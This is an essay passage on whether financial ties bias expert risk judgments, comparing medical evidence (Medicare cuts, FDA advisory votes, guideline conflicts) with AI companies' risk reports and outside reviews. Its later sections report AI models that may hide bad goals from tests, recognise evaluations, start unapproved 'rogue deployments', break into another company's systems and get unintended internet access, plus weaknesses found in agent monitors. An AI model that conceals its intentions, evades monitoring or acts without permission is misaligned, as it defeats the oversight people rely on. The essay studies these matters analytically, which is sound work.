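Research on doctors fills two gaps in the banking evidence. Researchers can see how doctors respond to a smaller financial stake when a government cuts what it pays for a treatment. In expert panel votes on new drugs, they can also compare advisers who have ties to the companies with advisers who have none.

### A treatment that stopped paying

Most prostate cancers need male hormones to grow. Androgen deprivation therapy cuts off the supply, usually with an injection every few months. It helps some men with advanced tumours live longer. But trials have not shown that the therapy alone prolongs life for men with small, slow-growing tumours, and it can cause fractures, diabetes and heart disease. In the early 2000s American urologists gave it to many of these men anyway. They bought the drugs at a large discount, and Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older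 people, paid them far more than the drugs had cost. Medicare then cut its payments moderately in 2004 and by about half in 2005.

Shahinian, Kuo and Gilbert (2010), in *Reimbursement policy and androgen-deprivation therapy for prostate cancer*, studied 54,925 men diagnosed with the disease between 2003 and 2005. Among men whom the therapy was unlikely to help, the share receiving it fell from 38.7% in 2003 to 30.6% in 2004 and 25.7% in 2005. The share did not fall among men for whom trials had shown a benefit. In less certain cases between these groups, it fell only in 2005, after the larger cut in reimbursement. The researchers, quoted by HealthDay, say this pattern fits the idea that money was driving the change.

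If they are right, money had the most influence where the evidence was weakest, as supporters of cash pay would expect. The urologists also gave up doubtful treatments without giving up useful ones. A company that pays its risk judges in cash would similarly hope for fewer careless approvals without an increase in needless delays.

But doctors can change a treatment without changing their beliefs. Suppose a urologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of benefiting from the injections. While they are profitable, she treats anyone whose chance is above 15%. Once they are not, she treats only people above 25%, so she stops treating this patient even though she still thinks his chance is 20%. Medicare's records show what doctors billed for, not what they thought, so researchers cannot use them to tell her apart from a urologist who had talked herself into believing in the drug and changed her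 mind when it stopped being profitable. The loan officers on a volume bonus seem to have been more like the first urologist, since they approved more loans but barely changed their ratings.

Many urologists may have kept their beliefs. Weight, Klein and Jones report in *Androgen deprivation falls as orchiectomy rates rise after changes in reimbursement* that as use of the drugs fell, more men had their testicles surgically removed, which also cuts off the hormones. Some urologists apparently switched to surgery because they still thought their patients needed the treatment. However, some of these operations may have been for men with advanced cancer, who needed either the drugs or surgery.

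### Salaried doctors cut back too

If profit was the main reason for the doubtful treatments, doctors who earned a fee for each one should have cut back more than doctors on a salary. Shahinian and Kuo (2015) checked this in *Reimbursement cuts and changes in urologist use of androgen deprivation therapy* by comparing 2,214 urologists with and without ties to teaching hospitals. Academic urologists, those with such ties, were more likely to earn a salary.

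| Share of patients receiving the therapy for a doubtful reason | 2002 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic urologists | 44.7% | 41.9% | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| Other urologists | 49.0% | 48.2% | 40.1% | 33.6% |

Academic and non-academic urologists both reduced their use of the therapy by about 15 percentage points between 2002 and 2007. The odds that a patient would receive it were about 30% higher with a non-academic urologist, both before and after the payment cuts.

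Something other than the doctors' pay was therefore probably involved. From 2005, a series of prominent papers showed that the therapy could have life-threatening side effects. Its use also fell where doctors had no such profit to lose. In Ontario it declined slowly from the late 1990s, and in the US veterans' health service, claims for the drugs fell by 16.8% between 2004 and 2007. New evidence of harm could also explain the pattern in the 2010 study, because a doctor who learns that a drug is dangerous will first stop giving it to patients it was unlikely to help.

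Money probably had some effect. The biggest fall in the table came in 2005, the year of the biggest cut, while Ontario's decline was gradual. Working at a teaching hospital is only a rough sign that a doctor earns a salary. Shahinian and Kuo conclude that lower payments and worries about side effects both contributed. Salaried urologists may also have copied their fee-earning colleagues, first in using the drugs freely and then in holding back. Nobody has tested this, but evaluators paid in cash might similarly absorb the optimism of colleagues who own shares.

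Much of the doubtful treatment continued. In 2005 the men least likely to benefit still received the therapy at two-thirds of the 2003 rate. *Hormonal Therapy Patterns in Older Men with Prostate Cancer* (2025) reports that between 2010 and 2019, 25% to 28% of men with low-risk cancer received hormone therapy as their primary treatment, contrary to guidelines. Medicare had not removed the whole financial stake. From 2005 it paid 106% of the drugs' average sales price, but a 6% margin is a much weaker incentive than the old one.

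Skolarus, Hawley and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking overuse of androgen deprivation therapy for prostate cancer*, looked for other reasons by surveying urologists in a society for government doctors. They asked what the urologists would do about a patient who was already receiving the therapy without good evidence that he needed it. Of the 84 who replied, 27% said they would not, or probably would not, recommend stopping. Those whose patients worried about the effect of stopping were more reluctant to recommend it. In earlier interviews, some urologists had called the treatment reasonable based on their own experience. Only 13% of those invited took the survey, so the true share may be far from 27%. But a doctor who continues the therapy because she trusts her own experience, or dislikes alarming a patient, would have the same reason to continue whatever Medicare paid her.

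### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether particular drugs are safe and effective enough to sell. The committees vote, but the agency makes the final decision, so an adviser has about as much power as an outside reviewer of an AI model. Advisers must declare any shares, consulting fees, grants or other ties to the drug's maker or its competitors.

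*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one adviser declared a conflict at 73% of them, but advisers rarely had to withdraw. To see whether conflicts affected votes, the researchers compared advisers at the same meeting, using the 23 meetings that had a split vote and at least one voter with a conflict. Advisers with a conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug (relative risk 1.10, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17).

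The increase came from advisers with ties to the sponsor's competitors, who were 20% more likely to vote for the drug even though its approval might reduce those competitors' sales. Advisers with ties to the sponsor itself were 26% less likely to vote for it, but that estimate comes from only 11 meetings, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 61% less likely to 39% more likely.

Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the advisers with the most serious ties to sponsors. They also suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a favourable attitude to the industry. If so, that attitude could explain both the tie and the vote, and an adviser who gave up the money would vote the same way. Similarly, people who hold shares in an AI company may have been optimists before they owned any.

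The researchers then recounted the votes without the advisers who had conflicts. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, and more favourable at eight. It did not change at four. The recount did not reverse the result of any meeting.

Excluding paid advisers would have changed the outcome of a 2005 meeting, outside the study's sample, on three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, while other advisers cast 56% of theirs in favour. Without the paid consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

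A few biased votes usually don't change an FDA committee's decision, because most of its members have no conflict of interest. A company that pays nearly everyone in shares doesn't have that protection, because if all nine people who review a model own shares, no one without a conflict can outvote them.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

A much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), did find that advisers with ties only to the sponsor favoured it. The study analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers between 1997 and 2011. The last column of the table below shows what its odds ratios would mean if, for illustration, an adviser with no ties had a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor.

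| Adviser's ties | Odds ratio, compared with no ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sits on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

The result for ties to both the sponsor and its competitors was not statistically significant. Pham-Kanter concludes that only exclusive ties bias advisers, so the FDA should treat the two kinds differently. This is plausible, since a consultant with many clients has less to lose by offending one of them. However, the odds ratios of 1.49 and 1.16 differ by only about 0.9 standard errors (a rough calculation from her p-values), so the difference could easily be chance.

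If the pattern in the FDA votes is real, a company might try to reduce bias by spreading a judge's shares across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so that she has little reason to favour one over the others. But she would still lose money by warning of a danger that all their models shared. The FDA votes cannot show how she would respond to that conflict, because each vote concerned a particular product.

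FDA advisers who owned a stake in the sponsor but not in its competitors were more likely to vote for the sponsor than advisers with no ties, according to a summary of the study, The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016). This is the most relevant finding for equity, but the advisers, like stock analysts, may have bought the shares because they already thought well of the company. Selection probably also explains part of the very large effect for members of company advisory boards, since a company is unlikely to invite someone who dislikes its drugs.

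The advisers' holdings were also small by the standards of AI companies. At the time of Lurie and colleagues' study, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in a company that the meeting might affect. Only 30% of the investments that advisers declared exceeded $25,000. An employee with $6 million in Anthropic shares holds 60 times the FDA's limit, so her bias could be much larger than any found in these votes.

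### What happened when conflicted advisers left

In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that the link between FDA advisers' conflicts of interest and their votes depends on how researchers define a conflict. Advisers with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. An adviser's expertise and other characteristics predicted votes better than financial ties did.

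Cooper and Golec also studied an act of Congress that in effect kept advisers with conflicts off the committees. After the act, advisers' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased, which was not what Congress had intended. Cooper and Golec therefore warn that removing financial conflicts can lower the decision-makers' expertise. The drugs under review may also have changed after the act, so the exclusions may not have caused the whole increase in approval votes.

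This is a warning more about replacing judges than about changing how they are paid. An AI company can keep an expert as a judge by buying out her shares, but may lose her if it bans shareholders from judging. The FDA case also shows that removing a reason for optimism may not make a company's decisions more cautious. Less expert judges may miss signs of danger that a shareholder would have noticed and perhaps played down.

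The FDA still makes exceptions for expertise. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined 17 meetings about opioids between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA invited an average of about 29 members to each meeting, and its checks led to 15 withdrawals in total. It gave one member a waiver for a financial conflict because it needed that person's expertise and did not think the interest was substantial. An AI company could similarly bar shareholders from judging its models and publish the reason for any exception.

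Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that conflicts affect advisers' votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings, where those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. But speakers volunteer, and companies can help supportive ones attend. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting. The difference between speakers and advisers may therefore reflect who gets to speak more than how money affects judgment.

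A tie to industry can also be indirect. FDA committees include representatives of patients and consumers, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied how common these ties are and noted that the FDA has paid less attention to them than to scientists' conflicts of interest. Outside reviewers who hope for donations from Anthropic's staff have a similar indirect tie to the company.

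### Guidelines and expert opinion

Medical experts judge evidence in guidelines for other doctors, review articles and opinion pieces, as well as on drug committees. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, combined studies of all of these and found that financial conflicts were associated with favourable recommendations of drugs and devices (relative risk 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). If half of the documents without conflicts recommended a drug, about 63% of those with conflicts would, with an interval from about 55% to 72%.

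The evidence is weaker for any one type of document. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives an estimate for clinical guidelines alone that is again 1.26, but the interval runs from 0.93 to 1.69, so financial conflicts might have no effect on guidelines.

An increase from 50% to 63% is a shift of about 0.5 in log-odds. Pham-Kanter's odds ratio for ties only to the sponsor corresponds to a shift of 0.4, and the drop in accuracy in Engelmann and colleagues' first experiment with money was also about 0.5. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the three studies measured different things. An effect this size would be a real bias in a risk judge, but less than half as large as the one in the virus example.

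Even this could be too high, because the medical evidence is mostly correlational. Nejstgaard and colleagues stress that the studies they combined are open to confounding, since something else may have influenced both the conflicts and the recommendations. A company may hire an expert because she already admires its drug, and if she is right to admire it, her favourable recommendation is not biased. On the other hand, researchers who rely on disclosures will miss undeclared conflicts and wrongly count some experts as independent, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

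As with the stock analysts, better evidence would come from following the same experts as their financial ties begin and end. Medicare's payment cuts come closest, since the researchers observed the same profession before and after the cuts. But the cuts affected what doctors earned from prescribing, not from judging evidence for others.

### Specialties and favourite therapies

Doctors can also favour a treatment that no company pays them to recommend. Experts disagree about whether women in their forties at average risk of breast cancer should have routine mammograms, which find some cancers early but also raise false alarms. In *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines*, Norris, Burda and colleagues examined 12 guidelines on this question, with a total of 178 physician authors. Nejstgaard and colleagues report that guidelines with a radiologist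 among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (relative risk 2.10).

That effect is larger than the 1.26 for financial conflicts, but the interval is very wide, from 0.92 to 4.77. With so few guidelines, a couple of different decisions would have changed the result. Nejstgaard and colleagues found no other study of specialty to combine it with, and concluded that it is uncertain whether non-financial conflicts affect recommendations.

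Specialists also have a financial interest in their specialty. Radiologists read mammograms for a living, so a recommendation to screen millions more women would bring them work. They may also favor screening because they know more about mammograms or remember the patients whose cancers they caught. A risk judge who works on safeguards has a similar mix of reasons to trust those safeguards.

Research on psychotherapy separates belief from money somewhat better. Psychologists call a researcher's preference for one therapy over another "researcher allegiance", which differs from the loyalty to an employer that the forensic psychologists showed. Researchers often find that their preferred therapy works best. This might be because they are biased, or because they came to prefer the therapy after good trials showed it worked.

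Munder and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart with a meta-analysis of 79 comparisons of therapies from 48 studies of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. According to *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, allegiance was more strongly linked to results in studies with weaker methods. If researchers were only backing the therapies that worked best, the link should have been about as strong in the well-run studies. This suggests that at least part of the link is due to bias, although researchers who run weaker studies may differ in other ways.

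Allegiance may affect the evidence before anyone interprets it. In a trial run by an enthusiast, the therapists may be more committed to the favoured treatment and deliver the other one less well. Patients and therapists also know which therapy they are using, which researchers could hide if the treatment were a pill. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* gives poor training of therapists and failure to publish disappointing results as other possible causes.

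An AI evaluator has similar opportunities. If she expects a model to be safe, she may spend an afternoon trying to get dangerous advice out of it, while someone who expected trouble would have spent a week. Her results would support her belief, and a colleague who checked only how she interpreted the transcripts would find nothing wrong.

*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (2025) describes trials that control for researchers' allegiance to a therapy by having supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side's treatment. It also cites research suggesting that allegiance may have less effect when researchers know about it and accept that it could influence them. An AI company could similarly ask one evaluator who thinks a model is safe and another who thinks it is dangerous to design the model's tests together, so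 that neither could quietly make them too easy or too hard.

### Beliefs and spending

Some of the strongest evidence that doctors' beliefs matter comes from regional differences in American health care spending. Medicare's average spending per patient, adjusted for prices, ranges from under $7,000 in some regions to nearly $14,000 in others, according to NBER's *Regional Variation in Health Care* (2014). Differences in illness and income do not explain the gap.

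Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, surveyed doctors and patients about hypothetical cases and compared their answers with Medicare spending. Patients' preferences explained little of the variation in spending. The organisation of doctors' practices explained some of it, and doctors' beliefs about treatment explained the most. Cutler and colleagues estimate that 35% of spending on end-of-life care and 12% of spending on heart attack patients is associated with beliefs that clinical evidence does not support.

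This seems to support Thomas's view that money is a minor influence compared with the people around a judge and the ideas they share. But a comparison of regions can detect only influences that vary between them. Traditional Medicare pays doctors a fee for each service all over the country. If those fees led doctors everywhere to order too many tests, spending would be higher in every region, and comparing regions would not reveal the effect.

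A survey of risk judges at an AI company could mislead in the same way. Suppose owning shares lowers every judge's log-odds of danger by 1, while friendships with colleagues lower some judges' by 0.2 and others' by 0.6. The shares would cause more of the bias, even though friendship would explain all the differences between judges.

Beliefs can also come from money. A doctor who has earned fees from a procedure for 20 years may sincerely believe in it, partly because it has paid her well, and a survey would record that as a belief. Cutler and colleagues show that mistaken beliefs are expensive, but that doesn't establish where the beliefs came from. Their source matters to an AI company mainly when it hires, because a new judge paid in cash would still have any beliefs that came from her training or profession.

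### Should a belief count as a conflict of interest?

Medical organisations disagree about whether to treat beliefs, careers and friendships as conflicts of interest. A survey cited by Bero and Grundy found that 57% of the core clinical journals in the US National Library of Medicine ask authors to disclose at least one kind of non-financial conflict. NICE, which writes the UK's national treatment guidelines, goes further than many others. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, its definition of a "personal non-pecuniary interest" includes having publicly expressed a clear opinion that others could reasonably see as prejudicing a fair reading of the evidence.

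Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue against this approach. They do not think scientists are neutral. They think everyone has a background and opinions, so calling these conflicts makes conflicts look unavoidable and weakens the will to remove the financial ones. They propose three tests for a true conflict of interest:

1. A person could in theory get rid of it. A researcher can sell shares but cannot give up her training.
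2. It biases people in a consistent direction. Company funding favours the company, while a scientist who wants to be famous could become so on either side of a debate.
3. Its influence can spread well beyond one person, as when the tobacco industry's money distorted a whole field of research on second-hand smoke.

A risk judge's shares clearly pass the first two tests, and they also pass the third if a company pays nearly all its staff in equity. Her identity as a careful scientist would fail the first. Friendships can be conflicts of interest on this account, because people predictably help their friends, but Bero and Grundy think the effects of friendships rarely extend beyond the immediate situation.

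They also worry about who would be excluded from panels, and cite an analysis of advisers whom the FDA had excluded for "intellectual conflicts of interest". Each exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had never excluded anyone for supporting a drug. At an AI company that used a definition like NICE's, Carlsmith's public estimate of the danger would count as an interest, while a colleague who thought the danger was negligible but had never said so would have nothing to declare. If the company excluded people with such interests, it would probably end up with more optimistic judges.

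Others think that medicine has paid too little attention to non-financial interests. *Understanding “interests”* (2025) says that researchers have studied these less than money, but cites growing evidence that they can cause problems for physicians and researchers. The interests it lists as concerns include strong beliefs, career ambitions, status, and the wish to get along with or impress others. According to *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, Marc Rodwin would follow the legal definition of a conflict of interest and count both financial incentives and "conflicting loyalties", including loyalty to a viewpoint, a colleague or an institution. *Beyond Money* applies the idea of non-financial conflicts to doctors who refuse on moral grounds to provide a treatment, and criticises the usual assumption that money is the only serious problem.

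In 2005, a Scottish judge hearing a smoker's lawsuit against Imperial Tobacco thought that the company's highly paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid experts, who had devoted their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy cite the case as an example of what can happen when people focus on non-financial interests. The judge was right that devoting a career to a subject can bias an expert, but that career may also be why she understands the evidence.

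Bero and Grundy's tests help decide which interests an organisation can remove, but they do not measure how much bias each interest causes. A judge's pride in her safeguards could distort her estimate more than her shares do, even though nobody could make her give it up. The second test can also have a different result for a group than for an individual. Scientists in general may seek fame on either side of a question, but most people at one AI company probably want to believe that their company is responsible, so their identities would bias them in the same direction. Radiologists may likewise share a bias about mammograms. Bero is also an author of the study on mammography guidelines, so the dispute is more about how to handle such influences than about whether they exist.

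Bero and Grundy want organisations to go beyond disclosing financial conflicts and remove or limit them. In their example of a panel that awards research grants, the chair has no financial conflicts, fewer than half the members have any, and those members leave the room for the decisions that affect them. For beliefs and backgrounds, they recommend reflexivity, in which people state openly how these might affect their work. Each prospective member writes a short statement of her views and experience, and the organisers choose members whose views and experience contrast.

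An AI company could adopt both parts by paying its risk judges in cash and making sure that some of them already thought its models were dangerous before they joined. Selection would make the second part harder to do with existing staff, so the company would probably have to hire some judges from outside and pay them enough to make up for the awkwardness of disagreeing with all their colleagues.

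## Evidence from AI companies and their outside reviewers

Since 2025 Anthropic has shown some of its risk assessments to reviewers it neither employs nor pays in shares, and they have published their own conclusions about the same models. If shares make judges too optimistic, these reviewers should rate the risk higher than Anthropic's staff do. So far they have agreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk, but have often thought its evidence too weak to support that conclusion.

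### One assessment, two reviews

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4, acting on its own, would do something that later contributed to a catastrophe. They judged this risk to be very low but "not completely negligible". Karnofsky, a co-author, had by then joined Anthropic and was married to its president, so he had a very large conflict of interest.

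Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and an outside group, METR, reviewed the assessment. Anthropic presumably pays the internal team's members in shares, as it does its other employees. Both teams saw evidence that the public did not, and both endorsed the verdict while doubting some of the arguments. Bowman describes the outcome the same way in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

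METR's agreement is weak evidence against a large bias from shares. Opus 4 often failed at tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, so its inability to cause a catastrophe may have been obvious to everyone, and a stake distorts judgment least when the evidence is clear. METR and Anthropic also recruit from the same small circle. Ajeya Cotra, now on METR's technical staff, used to study AI takeover at Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky and Carlsmith also worked. If people in that circle share a mistaken belief about AI, METR's agreement will not reveal it.

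METR's questions uncovered an error that favored Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A single error is not enough to tell whether bias or carelessness caused it.

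METR's list of objections also shrank, from six significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier draft of its review to three and nine in the published version. Anthropic had corrected many of the faults. But reviewers who spend two months in a shared chat channel with a company's staff may also come to adopt the company's views, and outsiders can't tell how many objections, if any, METR dropped for that reason.

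### The right answer for the wrong reasons

METR's later reviews were more critical of Anthropic's reasoning.

| Subject | Anthropic's verdict on the risk | METR's verdict | METR's opinion of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 (October 2025) | Very low | Agrees | Mostly adequate |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Very low | Agrees | Several supporting claims are weak |
| Opus 4.6 automating research (May 2026) | Very low | Agrees | Evidence is inadequate |

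Anthropic's argument about the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 relied partly on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) calls this uncertain, because models can often tell when someone is testing them. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR said it would have been less confident in Anthropic's conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore rested partly on a few weeks of public use, which provide little evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

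The third review concerned the risk that a model would cause a catastrophe by taking over research in some field. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's verdict if it had relied on the company's report alone. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It also found that Anthropic's summary of the employee survey counted a missing answer as a "no", which again made the model look safer. Most of the people who answered the survey, and most of those who interpreted it, own shares, so equity could have biased both the answers and the interpretation.

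METR's main complaint in all three reviews is that Anthropic was more confident than its evidence allowed. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary reviewing, because anyone who checks a reassuring report for gaps will mostly find places where it is too reassuring. A better test would be to give METR an equally long report arguing that a model is dangerous and see whether it found as many gaps.

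The matching verdicts are also less informative than they look, because both are given in words rather than numbers. If Anthropic's staff put the risk at 0.1% and METR's reviewers put it at 0.5%, both might well call it "very low". Yet those estimates differ by 1.6 in log-odds, more than the evaluator's 3% and the disinterested reader's 10% in the virus example. Anthropic and METR could easily check for such a gap by each writing down a number before seeing the other's.

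### What the reviewers depend on

METR is unusually independent financially. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. It has never accepted money from an AI company, and it cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies. It appears to have tightened that last rule, since its founder, Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from such employees within limits. It does accept extensive free use of the companies' models.

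METR also needs the companies' permission to see anything secret, and sometimes to publish. Its reviews of the two sabotage reports went through Anthropic under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the second review, but METR only reworded one minor point. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

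A company's veto over reviews can bias the public record even if every reviewer is honest. If the company blocks only the harshest reviews, outsiders will see mostly agreement and conclude that shareholders and non-shareholders think alike. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it did not stop METR from calling Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no approval rights over the report, but they could withdraw from the exercise without anyone being told. The report concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the design of the exercise and some of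 its judgment calls. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting what companies wanted to remove. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and it stands by its conclusions. But its account closely resembles Ke and Yu's explanation of why stock analysts please the managers who give them information, and this kind of influence can occur even if no one at METR owns shares in the companies.

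Some of the clearest challenges to insiders' confidence have come from outside reviewers with closer access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. The reviewers could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

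The METR employee at Anthropic had no shares to protect, but also had not built the monitoring and had three weeks to spend almost entirely on looking for weaknesses in it. Saunders's advice to distrust people who have worked hard on a system would also give reason to expect this result. An Anthropic employee from another team who held shares might have found the same weaknesses given the same time.

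### Government testers, and a company that raised its own estimate

The UK AI Security Institute pays its staff from public funds. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This result fits Anthropic's low estimates and comes from people with no financial stake in Anthropic's share price, although a model that recognised the simulation might have behaved better than usual. The institute also helps fund METR, so the two organisations' findings are not fully independent.

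OpenAI did not play down the biological risk from GPT-5.6 either. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the whole model family in OpenAI's "High" category for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the version SecureBio tested beat every earlier model on three of four tests of knowledge, which is consistent with that rating. But the High rating led OpenAI to add safeguards, not to cancel the release, so it cost shareholders fairly little. A rating that would have kept the model off the market would be a better test of OpenAI's honesty.

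Anthropic has also become more worried about its own models. In April 2026 it called the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models. By August it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's August report also revealed that, for eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on the models.

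All this came out three months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when its employees had more reason than ever to want good news. If equity strongly distorted their reports, they would be unlikely to report more danger then. But a company about to list can be sued for hiding serious risks from investors, so the threat of lawsuits may have encouraged candour despite the employees' equity. The models had also become more capable, so an unbiased estimate of the danger might have risen more than the published one did.

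Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's new rating, since the uncertainty justifies a rating of at least low. Like METR, Mowshowitz objects more to the company's argument than to the rating itself. Mowshowitz disputes the claim that Anthropic would notice a badly misbehaving model, pointing out that models in one set of tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times before the company discovered it. Anthropic found the problem only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

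### Forecasters with nothing at stake

Surveys can compare many more people, but their questions are vaguer. In the best-known comparison, people outside the industry gave lower estimates of AI risk than people inside it. If financial stakes were the main influence on these estimates, we would expect the opposite.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reports the results, which include estimates from specialists and from superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, who typically had no career in AI to protect, was 0.38%. The group with less at stake in AI gave the lower estimate, by 2.1 in log-odds.

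This doesn't mean that a stake in AI makes people more pessimistic. Few of the specialists were paid in AI companies' shares, and many had chosen to study AI risk because it already worried them. The superforecasters knew less about the subject and may have relied on how rarely past predictions of doom came true, which is sensible for most questions but perhaps not for AI risk.

Having nothing at stake also did not make the superforecasters accurate. The tournament also asked whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so both groups had been too sceptical, the superforecasters more so. A person who expects slow progress will tend to expect less danger this century, although underestimating progress is not the same as underestimating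 danger.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues describe a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the risk spent weeks on each other's arguments. Neither side moved much. By the end, the worried group, all of them specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Evidently people can hold firmly to a very low estimate that experts dispute without being paid to.

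Surveys of people closer to the industry give figures between those two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences, some from universities and some from companies. Their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, begun in 2025, comes closer to a comparison by employer. It found no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. However, most of its questions were about how fast AI would improve and spread, which an employee can discuss candidly without endangering a product.

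None of these surveys sorted people by how much equity they held. "Industry" includes both people whose shares would lose little value if a model were delayed and people whose whole fortune depends on its release. An AI company could survey its own staff anonymously, asking for their risk estimates and the rough value of their shares, and then compare people who joined in the same year for the same kind of job. Even then, employees who kept their shares might differ in other ways from those who sold.

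### An academic who looked away

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and one of the founders of modern AI, has described how a researcher can avoid thinking about AI risk without being paid to. In an August 2023 essay on the psychology of facing catastrophic risks, he recalled that he had known the arguments for years and had read a leading book on them, but did not take them seriously until the months after ChatGPT's release. He thought that researchers want to feel good about their work, and that this had made it hard for him to accept that his own might contribute to a disaster.

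His case supports the view that identity can bias judgment as money does. But he had a financial interest for at least part of the period, because he had co-founded Element AI, an AI company that was sold in 2020. People who change their minds also tend to explain their old view by a flaw in themselves. In 2018 it may simply have been reasonable to think the danger was remote.

Bengio changed his mind because he saw a machine do something he hadn't expected machines to do until much later. Removing a stake can't explain the change, since his reputation still rested on the same research in 2023 as it had in 2018. Better evidence may be the only remedy a company can offer for a bias rooted in identity, because the company can't remove a person's stake in their life's work.

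### Shareholders who say the risk is high

Carlsmith accepted Anthropic's shares despite estimating a double-digit percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity's future. He also wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose stake is worth about $28 billion, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly.

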